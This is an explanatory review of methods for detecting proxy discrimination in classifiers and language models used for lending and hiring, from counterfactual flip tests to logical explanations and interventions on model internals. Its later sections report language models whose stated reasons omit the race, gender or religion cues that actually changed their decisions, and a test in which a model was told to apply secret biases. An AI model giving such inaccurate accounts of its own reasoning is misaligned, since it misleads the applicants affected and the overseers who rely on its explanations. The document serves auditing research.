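| Dataset | Accuracy of the second classifier | Flips in the disadvantaged group | Flips in the advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, by gender | 85% | 77–81% | 7–10% |
| US incomes with fewer features, by gender | 74% | 37–95% | 3–19% |
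| US crime, by race | 95% | 78–85% | 4–8% |
| German credit, by gender | 69% | 0–71% | 29–39% |

For the second row, the researchers removed gender, age, marital status and race, as well as every feature strongly correlated with any of them. The second classifier still predicted gender with 74% accuracy from the remaining six features, compared with 68% for always guessing "man".

The German results are much less reliable. Men make up 69% of that dataset, so the second classifier was no more accurate than always guessing "man". The test set also contained only 100 people. Goethals and colleagues left this dataset out because it had too few people with unfavourable outcomes in each group.

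Both methods require an auditor to have data on people's protected attributes, as does conditioning for Shapley values. PreCoF uses the data to sort explanations by group, and Cornacchia and colleagues use them to train the second classifier.

Replacing an accurate second classifier with another type changed the results little for the full income data and the crime data. How the counterfactuals were generated could matter much more. For one model trained to reduce bias, the difference between women's and men's flip rates on the smaller set of income features was 33 percentage points with invented cases and 86 with real ones. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) uses a related measure that gives more weight to the counterfactuals most similar to the original person. Some differences between groups may come from the search itself, since *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence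 (AI)* (2026) cites evidence that counterfactuals for minority groups are more sensitive to small changes in the data.

### Legitimate features can produce the same pattern

Suppose a lender's model used only income, and men earned more than women on average. The second classifier would learn to associate high incomes with men. Raising a woman's income until the model approved her could then change the second classifier's prediction from woman to man, even though the lender applied the same minimum income to everyone.

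This may account for much of the result on US incomes. Cornacchia and colleagues' figures imply that about 85% of the high earners in the data are men. Even a model that predicted every income correctly would give most of its favourable predictions to men, and about 85% of counterfactuals drawn at random from real high earners would be men. When the researchers searched among real cases, the flip rate for women was 84% to 86%. A high flip rate may therefore reflect unequal outcomes in the data and does not by itself show that a model uses gender as a stand-in for anything.

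The flip rate can also give very different results from other measures of fairness. With the smaller set of income features, the neural network recognised male and female high earners at rates only 1.7 percentage points apart, the smallest gap among the ten models tested, which included three designed to reduce bias. But its flip rates differed by 92 points, the largest gap of the ten. Cornacchia and colleagues regard the measures as complementary, but an auditor who saw only the gap in flip rates would probably overestimate the problem.

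To identify individual proxies, they correlated the change in each feature with the change in the second classifier's estimate that the person was a man. The correlations were highest for working hours (0.57) and years of education (0.54). Both carry information about gender in these data, but they are also obvious reasons for earning more. Goethals and colleagues face the same problem with LSAT scores and marital status, and leave it to policymakers to decide whether using them is justified.

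*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares explanations only between people from different groups who have similar merits, to account for legitimate differences in credit decisions. This makes the comparison fairer, but someone must first decide which features count as merit, and those features may also carry information about group membership.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes setting known proxies to the values of an advantaged group and measuring how the outcome changes. If a decision uses none of these proxies, the change is zero. In the loan example, setting area to 0 would reveal an effect that the applicant's closest counterfactual missed, but the auditor would already have to suspect area. The method also explains the result with a linear model fitted to the original system's scores, and a linear model may describe a more complicated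 system poorly.

### Can a test change someone's race and nothing else?

Some tests change the protected attribute itself. The explicit part of PreCoF does this. So does counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues that uses a causal model to check whether a prediction would be the same if the person belonged to another group. *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chakraborti, Patra and Noble, 2019) extends the definition to questions such as whether it was fair to hire one person and not another. Its test, too, changes the protected attributes of both people.

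Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that such changes always make sense. One of their examples is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan". Assessing this claim requires knowing what race is. If races do not exist, as some philosophers argue, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, changing Nora's race would probably change other parts of her life too. Race would be easier to change if it were simply a biological trait, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated.

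They also object that there is no neutral way to decide which imagined situation is most similar to the real one, and that different choices can make the same claim true or false. The objection applies to all counterfactual explanations, including those that change only debt or income, because choosing a distance measure means choosing what counts as most similar.

Kusner and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers can vary a particular aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on how to perceive race either, so researchers must still specify what they are changing.

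One possible reply to these objections is to limit the claim to the model. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) notes that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, changing one detail and running it again shows exactly how that detail affects the output. If changing the entry "Latina" reverses the decision, the model used that entry. This seems a good way to tell whether a model uses race explicitly. It does not show what would have happened if Nora had grown up in another group, because her income and address might also have been different.

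The objection about race is weaker against tests for proxies. Changing the area on a loan form does not require anyone to imagine the applicant with a different race. PreCoF uses race only to sort the results, and a flip in Cornacchia and colleagues' test means only that a changed record looks more like those of another group. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) suggests that such findings can also prompt research into the social causes behind the data.

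These tests still depend on how someone has divided people into groups. For the crime data, Cornacchia and colleagues combined Black, Asian and Hispanic people into one category called "Others", so their results cannot show whether a model treats one of these groups worse than the rest. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state which conception of race they have adopted, whom they consulted about it and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

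## Can logical explanations show that a decision rests on a proxy?

A search for the closest counterfactual needs a distance measure, and the choice of measure can keep a proxy out of the answer. Logical explanations do not need a distance measure. They are sets of features that guarantee a decision, or that could change it, with a proof that covers every possible input. An auditor who has all these sets can tell whether a decision depended on a feature, and sometimes whether the classifier would use that feature against somebody else. Showing that the feature is a proxy is harder, because it requires knowledge about people that the classifier does not contain.

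### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the other features. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if all the others stayed the same. "Minimal" means that the set no longer works if you take any feature out of it. For a classifier f and an input x, a set S

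- guarantees the decision if f(z) = f(x) for every input z that matches x on the features in S;
- can change the decision if f(z) ≠ f(x) for some input z that matches x on every feature outside S.

Suppose a lender declines applicants who have high debt and either live in area 1 or have low income, and approves all others. Ann and Ben both have high debt and live in area 1, but Ann's income is adequate and Ben's is low.

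| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {debt, area} | {debt, area} and {debt, income} |
| Contrastive reasons | {debt} and {area} | {debt} and {area, income} |

Moving to area 0 would get Ann approved, while Ben would need a higher income as well.

Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other. A set of features guarantees the decision only if changing the other features cannot alter it, so the set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that do this, and that the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason. For example, each of Ben's sufficient reasons must contain debt and either area or income.

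It follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. A complete list of contrastive reasons therefore reveals no feature that a complete list of sufficient reasons would miss. But it can make the dependence easier to see, because if a contrastive reason contains only one feature, like Ann's {area}, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason.

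This duality holds only when the foil is "any other decision". In the three-class loan model, changing either debt or income could get the original applicant approved, but she could reach Review only if both changed. With Review as the foil, the only contrastive reason is therefore {debt, income}. The set {debt} intersects that reason, but her debt does not guarantee a refusal, because a higher income would bring approval. Area appears in none of her reasons, since her debt is too high for a move to another area to matter. An auditor would have to look at other applicants to find the model's use of area.

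### Does every reason include the proxy?

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. Their examples of protected features include zip code, so area could be one too. If it is, Ann's refusal is biased, but Ben's is not, because {debt, income} was enough to refuse him.

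Ben's other reason, {debt, area}, is minimal, so high debt alone does not guarantee a refusal, and area must make the difference for someone. Darwiche and Hirth proved in general that a classifier makes at least one biased decision if and only if some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. An auditor who saw only Ben's refusal could therefore prove that the rule discriminates by area elsewhere, even though his refusal did not depend on area. A reason without area shows only that one decision is unbiased, so to show that the whole rule is unbiased, the auditor must establish that no reason for any decision contains area.

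Software often finds only one sufficient reason for a decision. It tries removing the features one at a time and keeps each one whose removal would allow a different decision, so the result can depend on the order. For Ben, trying area first gives {debt, income}, and trying income first gives {debt, area}. A lender could therefore hide the proxy by having the program try area first. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) instead scores each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Area would score 100% for Ann and 50% for Ben.

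Logical explanations can also reveal protected features that matter only in combination. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also meet at least one of three conditions: they passed an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and is a man from a rich hometown. Changing only his sex or only his hometown would not change the decision, so a test like PreCoF, which changes one feature at a time, would miss their influence. But both of his sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, and the college would reject him if both features changed.

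In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) applied the test to a small neural network that predicted whether technology workers would seek mental health treatment. The network used 19 yes-or-no features, including gender, and was right 74% of the time. Of its 1,257 predictions, 393 could not be explained without gender. Only family history was needed more often. But because gender was the only protected feature and had just two values, the auditor could have found the same 393 people by switching each person's gender entry and running the network again.

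Contrastive reasons were more revealing when Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many of the pixels that could reverse a decision on their own were at the edges of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use this flaw. The researchers could recognise the shortcut because they knew how the generator's images differed from real ones.

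### Defining a proxy by what it implies

Area counted against the rule above only because someone had listed it as a protected feature. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) try to identify unlisted proxies using background knowledge, meaning rules that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy for a protected attribute if, in some context, its value lets you deduce the attribute when the context and the rules alone would not. The context is a condition on other features, and at least one real person must fit it.

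One case study uses a simplified version of the German credit data, in which no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. Being single therefore implies being male among people borrowing for a car, so marital status is a proxy for gender in that group. A neural network classified an applicant called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation for this decision consisted of his age, savings, loan length, loan purpose and marital status. It did not include gender, but it covered only men because it included being single and borrowing for a car.

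Sonna and Grastien call such an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination. They count a decision as biased if each of its explanations either includes the protected attribute or covers only people with the same value of that attribute. They conclude that Yahya's approval was biased, although they give only one of his explanations and their definition requires checking all of them.

In the lending example, suppose everyone in area 1 belonged to the protected group. Ann's refusal would be biased, because her only sufficient reason covers nobody outside the group. Ben's refusal would not be, because the sufficient reason {debt, income} also applies to people outside the group.

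Two theorems show how much proxy detection depends on the background knowledge. If that knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, no feature can count as a proxy, because the rules give no way to deduce the attribute. An auditor with detailed rules about debt, income and area but none about race would find no proxies for race, whatever the classifier did.

The other theorem concerns a simpler test, which changes only the protected attribute. Whenever a proxy exists, two classifiers can treat every real person identically even though one passes this test and the other fails. To build such a pair, Sonna and Grastien start with a classifier that passes and pick a real person whose protected attribute the proxy reveals. Changing only that attribute produces somebody who cannot exist, such as a single woman borrowing for a car. They then reverse the decision for this impossible person.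 The new classifier fails the test, but its decisions for real applicants are the same as before.

An explanation that covers only men does not show that women are treated worse, so Sonna and Grastien add a test of fairness based on aptitude. Aptitude is whatever makes someone suitable for a loan, regardless of group, and it may appear differently in men's and women's records. A mapping pairs each explanation in one group with its equivalent in the other. The counterpart of Yahya's explanation keeps his age, savings and loan length but describes women who are not single. The network approves these women too, so Sonna and Grastien judge his decision both biased and fair. They conclude that fairness may sometimes require explanations that include a protected attribute or its proxies.

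That verdict is only as reliable as the mapping, which the analyst has to supply. Here the mapping counts age as part of aptitude, although the same paper lists age among the features that lenders should not use. A different mapping could have paired Yahya with women whom the network rejects.

### Fair explanations under constraints

Cooper and Bousdira (May 2026) took a different approach to the same problem in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*. They call the exact rules "constraints" and consider an explanation fair if it contains no protected feature. In their approach, an explanation needs to guarantee the decision only for people who could exist.

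*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) had shown that this change alone would create misleading explanations. Suppose a lender approves everyone in area 0, and everyone in area 1 belongs to the protected group. Being outside the group then guarantees approval, even though the lender does not use group membership. The remedy is to discard any explanation that covers strictly fewer possible people than another. Living in area 0 covers everyone outside the group and some members too, so it replaces the explanation based on membership.

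Ignoring constraints between features can make a fair decision look unfair. In one of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so being unemployed is enough to explain why someone is admitted. An explanation that ignores this constraint would also cite the fact that the person is not on maternity leave, so the decision would seem to depend on a protected feature.

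The opposite mistake is also possible. An adoption agency may consider whether a child is the same race as each parent, but must not consider whether the parents are the same race as each other. If any two of these three matches hold, the third must hold too. The table applies three rules to the possible cases.

| Child is the same race as | Parents are the same race | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
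| Both parents | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| One parent | No | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Neither parent | Yes | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Neither parent | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |

As written, rule 1 accepts a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. The table shows that it accepts all same-race couples and no others. For a child who matches both parents, the explanation without constraints is those two matches, which looks fair. With the constraint, the only remaining explanation is that the parents match each other, which is unfair.

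Cooper and Bousdira propose three definitions of a fair classifier:

- **Constrained unawareness.** Two possible people who differ only in protected features always get the same decision.
- **Existential fairness.** Every decision has at least one fair explanation.
- **Universal fairness.** Every explanation of every decision is fair.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness. All three are equivalent if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, but such links make proxies possible. Rule 2 is existentially fair, because one can always explain a rejection by pointing to a parent who does not match the child. It is not universally fair, because it rejects every mixed-race couple, so "the parents are of different races" is also a complete explanation. Rule 3 is universally fair.

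Constrained unawareness can miss a proxy made up of several features. In another example, employees who recently took parental leave are allowed to work from home, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. The company requires mothers to take both periods of leave and does not allow part-time men to take both. The exception therefore applies only to part-time women, although the rule does not use sex. The rule satisfies constrained unawareness, but the only explanation for refusing one of these women is that she is female and works part-time.

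Cooper and Bousdira's definitions can also disagree with Sonna and Grastien's. If everyone in area 1 belonged to the protected group, but some members also lived in area 0, the lending rule would pass all three of Cooper and Bousdira's tests. Ann's explanation would be {debt, area}, which contains no protected feature. Group membership could not replace area in that explanation, because the lender approves some members who have high debt and live in area 0. Under Sonna and Grastien's definition, the same refusal would be biased.

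If area and group membership matched perfectly, {debt, membership} would explain Ann's refusal just as well as {debt, area}. The rule would fail universal fairness but pass existential fairness. An auditor who accepted one fair explanation per decision would therefore clear a lender that used a perfect proxy, which is the clearest case of proxy use under Datta and colleagues' definition. Cooper and Bousdira suggest using a causal graph to decide whether features such as area should also count as protected, but whoever draws the graph must still make the hardest judgment.

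### The cost of a proof

Ignatiev and colleagues found all the reasons behind the decisions of medium-sized ensembles of decision trees on six datasets. For the German credit data, this took about 17 seconds per applicant and produced an average of 59 sufficient and 67 contrastive reasons. Few applicants would read them all, but a program could check each one for a protected feature.

Contrastive reasons can take much less computation to find than sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives an efficient way to list all contrastive reasons for a single decision tree, which is not possible in general for sufficient reasons. Because of the duality, this list includes every feature that matters to the decision. Contrastive reasons are harder to find for larger models. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), finding even the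 smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

Constraints increase the computation that testing requires. An auditor can test constrained unawareness with one run of a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for two possible people who differ only in protected features and get different decisions. To test existential fairness, the auditor must show that every person has a fair explanation that no unfair one supersedes, and Cooper and Bousdira concede that tests this complex are difficult to apply in practice.

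### Exact rules and uncertain facts

In the original loan example, 80% of the people in area 1 belong to the protected group. Sonna and Grastien's definition requires an exact rule, so area does not count as a proxy, however heavily the lender relies on it. The census data list one woman as a husband, and a method that allowed no exceptions would reject the rule that husbands are men because of that single record. Cooper and Bousdira treat exact constraints as a special case of statistical correlation and leave the general case to future work.

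One could instead flag any explanation that mostly covers members of one group, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, as with the statistical definitions of a proxy. Researchers have already relaxed the other half of the definition. Bassan and colleagues describe sufficient reasons that preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability δ:

P(f(z) = f(x) | z matches x on S) ≥ δ.

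This makes explanations shorter but can hide a proxy. Suppose half of all applicants live in area 1 and half have low incomes, independently of each other and of debt. The lender then declines 75% of people with high debt. If δ is 0.7, high debt alone is a sufficient reason for Ann's refusal, so the explanation omits area, even though moving her to area 0 would reverse the decision.

Somebody also has to supply the rules. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) extracts them automatically from the training data, keeping only those without exceptions. In a small sample of the census data, every married man was listed as a husband. The paper's example classifier used "husband" but not sex to predict a high income for one man. With the extracted rule, "married" and "male" can replace "husband" in the explanation, which reveals the link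 to sex. Like conditioning for Shapley values, this works only if the data record the protected attribute.

A rule extracted from data may also hold in that sample only by chance. The rule about single women and car loans describes one dataset, not borrowers in general. Sonna and Grastien's appendix includes an imaginary applicant, Hawa, who violates it.

Such an accident could even hide the lender's reliance on area. Suppose its records happened to contain nobody with high debt and an adequate income in area 0. The software would extract a rule that no such people exist. High debt would then guarantee a refusal for every applicant the rules allow, and area would disappear from Ann's explanation. Yu and colleagues therefore report which extracted rules each explanation relied on, so that a person can reject a rule like this one.

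## Do contrasts between classes or candidates reveal demographic proxies in language models?

A proof about a classifier's decisions needs a fixed list of features. A language model that reads biographies or résumés has no such list, because any word or combination of words might reveal someone's gender or race. Some researchers keep the text fixed and examine what inside the model separates two possible answers. Others change a detail about the person and check whether the answer changes. Most of the recent evidence about hiring comes from this second method. It shows that models respond to demographic signals, but it usually cannot explain a particular decision.

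### Contrasting two occupations

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, by Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, reports an early direct test of contrast between classes. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large to choose one of 27 occupations from a short biography. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns often revealed it. The classifier was right 87.5% of the time.

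The classifier turns each biography into a list of numbers, h, called its internal representation. The last layer has a list of weights, w, for each occupation. An occupation's score is w · h, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. If the fact is "paralegal" and the foil is "attorney", the margin is

w_fact · h − w_foil · h = u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil.

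This is margin attribution applied to the internal representation instead of the words.

To put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers ignore the other 25 occupations and calculate the fact's share of the two remaining probabilities. With S for the score, the softmax formula gives

p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) = exp(S_fact) / (exp(S_fact) + exp(S_foil)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S_fact) gives

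p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u · h)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of u · h. It equals 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows. Only the component of h along u can affect the share, because moving h at right angles to u leaves u · h unchanged.

The researchers then remove some information from the biography or its representation and measure

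δ = share before removal − share after removal.

A positive δ means the information favoured the fact. To remove gender, the method finds directions in h from which a linear classifier can predict it, and deletes them until no linear classifier can. Deleting a single direction r of length 1 changes the margin by (u · r)(r · h), so gender matters to the choice only if u has a component along r.

The table shows the pairs of occupations with the largest effects, along with the share of men in each occupation in the data.

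| Fact | Foil | δ after removing gender | Men in the fact's occupation | Men in the foil's occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 0.804 | 9% | 62% |
| Professor | Teacher | 0.225 | 55% | 41% |
| Accountant | Psychologist | 0.108 | 63% | 37% |
| Nurse | Physician | 0.084 | 9% | 47% |
| Teacher | Poet | 0.072 | 41% | 53% |

The first result is very large. A share cannot exceed 1, so an average fall of 0.804 means that the average share for "paralegal" ended up below 0.2. Without the gender information, the classifier would usually have ranked "attorney" above "paralegal" for people it had classified as paralegals. But these are the five largest effects among 702 possible pairings of a fact with a foil, so some of the smaller of the five could be partly due to chance.

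### Why similar occupations stand out

Most pairs in the table involve similar work but different proportions of men. The definition of u partly explains this. Biographies of paralegals and attorneys both mention the law, so much of that evidence cancels out and gender is one of the differences left.

The logistic scale also makes δ larger when the margin is close to zero, even if gender contributes the same amount. Suppose gender contributes 1.5 to the margin. If the margin is 1, removing gender reduces it to −0.5, and the fact's share falls from 0.73 to 0.38, so δ is about 0.35. If the margin is 8, as it might be for a paralegal compared with a composer, removing gender reduces it to 6.5, and the share falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9985, so δ is about 0.001. An auditor who wants to know how heavily a classifier relies on gender should therefore also check the change in the margin, which is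 1.5 in both cases.

Jacovi and colleagues also masked the names and pronouns in the biographies and measured δ again.

| Fact | Foil with the largest effect | δ | Foil with the smallest effect | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 0.105 | Composer | 0.0002 |
| Nurse | Physician | 0.035 | Paralegal | 0.0007 |
| Interior designer | Architect | 0.041 | Composer | 0.0008 |

Here too, contrasts between similar occupations reveal more. Names and pronouns mattered to the classifier's choice between "paralegal" and "attorney", but an auditor who asked only why it chose "paralegal" rather than "composer" would see almost no effect from them.

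Masking had only about an eighth as much effect on the choice between paralegal and attorney as removing gender from the representation. Other words in the biographies may also reveal gender, in which case the classifier was using hidden proxies. Alternatively, the removal may also have deleted information about the work itself. Since 91% of the paralegals are women, a description of typical paralegal work helps to predict gender, so deleting whatever predicts gender may delete some of that description. The two measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

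Nobody knows how much the classifier relied on gender, so the results cannot be checked against a known answer. The researchers tested the method on a different task by planting artificial words that marked each class, and the method ranked those words highest, but real biographies contain no such planted words.

A result of zero would not show that the classifier made no use of gender either. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find in the last layer, and an earlier layer may already have used gender. Something similar may have happened in another of their experiments, where a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another. Earlier research had found that such classifiers treat words like "no" as a sign of contradiction. Removing information about these words from the last layer gave inconclusive results. When the researchers instead added negations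 to sentences by hand without changing their meaning, they found a clear effect, with a δ of 0.195 for contradiction rather than entailment (where one sentence follows from the other).

### Changing a candidate's details

The biography experiments explain a decision by comparing two possible answers about one person. Recent hiring studies more often compare a model's answers about two versions of a person. For example, a researcher might ask why the model would interview an applicant called Jamal but not the same applicant called Greg. In Van Bouwel and Weber's scheme, this is a contrast between objects. The comparison resembles a field experiment in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

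Such an experiment can establish that a model uses a proxy, but not what else contributed to a decision, and it can test only the details that someone thought to change. An anonymised résumé can contain many details that hint at an applicant's background. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the résumés for a Tamil woman mention the Tamil language, classical Indian dance or volunteering at a temple, while those for a white man mention rugby or ice hockey. Together, such details may form a complex proxy.

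Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that the rest of the prompt can determine whether a bias appears. They asked models to screen real résumés for technology jobs and varied the name to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models they tested treated the groups almost equally. Adding details of a company's name, location and culture produced clear differences. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

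Information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tests a model with a short, artificial prompt could therefore miss a bias that appears in use.

### Race inferred from a college

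Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy that a legitimate résumé might contain. They removed the demographic information and added membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

A difference between colleges does not prove that the models inferred race, because colleges also differ in prestige, region and academic focus. To investigate, the researchers looked for race inside the models. They took a separate set of artificial examples, averaged the models' internal activity for Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction r associated with race. They then changed the activity v at every layer and every word to

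v′ = v − (v · r − b) r,

where r has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The new value along r is v′ · r = v · r − (v · r − b) = b, so every candidate ends up with the same value in that direction. They made a similar change for gender.

This reduced the gaps between colleges to below about 2.5 points, although the examples used to find the direction did not involve these colleges. The reduction is good evidence that the models partly treated the college as a sign of race, but it is not conclusive, because the direction may also carry information that merely correlates with race. In Datta and colleagues' terms, the researchers found an intermediate value associated with race and showed that changing it affects decisions.

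The intervention has two advantages over the biography experiment. It acts at every layer, so it can affect information that a model uses before the last layer. It also preserved most of the models' general ability. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Like the biography method, it requires examples labelled by group, and it works only on models whose internal activity the auditor can change.

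### Do stated reasons mention the proxy?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a proxy would be much easier to find if that reasoning mentioned it. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications of three commercial models in settings where the decisions showed a clear bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgment of that signal in its reasoning.

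Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences that models leave out. Their method has four main steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might affect decisions.
2. It creates two versions of each application, one that emphasises the detail and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
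4. The method reports the detail if it has a statistically significant effect and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision changes.

Seven models were tested on job, loan and university applications. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved or rejected a loan depending on a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, calling it an acceptable risk when it approved the loan and an insurmountable problem when it rejected it. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision changed.

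The hidden effects in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 points. The method also found possible proxies that its developers had not specified. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that this was partly an ethnic or cultural preference, not just a preference for multilingual candidates. In the loan task, two Gemma models favoured applicants with better English and a more formal tone.

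Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned a race-related detail in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. These mentions do not show whether race affected the decision. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the automatic check could wrongly count this as saying that the background mattered.

The check can also miss proxies. Suppose a model prefers a Howard graduate and praises the candidate's alumni network. Its stated reasons include the proxy but not race, so a search for race would find nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases. An auditor reading the answer might also take the network for an ordinary qualification.

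To test the method on known biases, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply particular ones, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the openly stated ones. The test shows that the method can find strong biases that someone has deliberately added, but it doesn't measure how many naturally occurring ones the method misses.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

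Changing one detail at a time does not show how much of an overall gap between groups comes from legitimate differences. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to separate that part of the gap from the rest. They created 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to reproduce how education, experience, names and home states vary with gender, race and age. Language models, including some that can read images, scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

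The researchers divide the total effect of a protected attribute into an effect through qualifications (education level and years of experience), an effect through names and addresses, and a direct effect that bypasses both. The next table uses invented average scores to show how to calculate the first two effects.

| | Names and addresses typical of women | Names and addresses typical of men |
|---|---|---|
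| **Qualifications typical of women** | 60 | 62 |
| **Qualifications typical of men** | 64 | 70 |

Switching the qualifications raises the score by 4 in the first column and 8 in the second, an average of 6. Switching the names and addresses raises it by 2 or 6, an average of 4. These averages are the Shapley values for two participants, and they add up to the full difference of 10.

The researchers analysed 120 combinations of occupation, model, résumé format and protected attribute. In 80 of them, the résumés did not state or show the protected attribute.

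| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé does not reveal the attribute explicitly | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through names and addresses only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and names or addresses | 53 of 120 |

An auditor who compared only average scores would miss the six cases in which the effects cancel out. The 53 cases in which both routes matter are a more common problem, because the auditor could not tell from the overall gap how much of it is due to names and addresses.

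The direct effects are harder to interpret. A text résumé in this dataset can reveal gender only through features such as the name, so gender should affect a model's decision only through those features. Yu, Park and Moon suggest that models infer gender from names or education, but by their own definitions that would be an indirect effect. For features with many categories, they merge the values into broader groups. If names are among these features, part of a name's influence may be counted as a direct effect. The 49 cases could then include proxy use that the method failed to attribute to names.

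The result also depends on which features count as qualifications. Karvonen and Marks found that a college can act as a proxy for race. Many employers, however, would treat it as part of a candidate's education. The schools in the artificial résumés are fictional, so that overlap cannot be tested with this dataset. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify the features differently and that they have no true measure of bias to check their estimates against. They suggest testing the method on models with known biases.

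### When names make little difference

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so some differences between groups are only noise. A fair test must show that changing the name affects the answer more than asking again does. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found that they had made this comparison incorrectly in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, where they compared the spread among six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated answers.

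The spread among six answers is larger than the difference between two even when the groups do not matter. Suppose a model approves any application with a probability of 10%. Two answers differ with probability

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Six answers are not all the same with probability

1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

The second figure is 2.6 times the first, even though there is no discrimination. For scores with normally distributed noise, the ratio is about 2.25. The draft had reported a ratio of roughly 2.4 as a substantial disparity, but almost all of that disparity came from the faulty comparison.

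The corrected study covers 7,909 decisions by four models about job candidates, loan applicants and patients. Each profile appears with names that signal six combinations of race and gender. The researchers tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, and found a statistically significant difference between groups in four, all involving hiring. Profiles with names that signalled white men received the lowest scores, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

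None of the tests on loans or patients found a significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models treat everyone equally in those tasks. The researchers used 12 profiles for each task, compared with 24 for hiring, and none of the four differences found in hiring had been significant with only the first 12 profiles. The test can detect a large bias that someone adds deliberately, but with so few profiles it could easily miss a small one.

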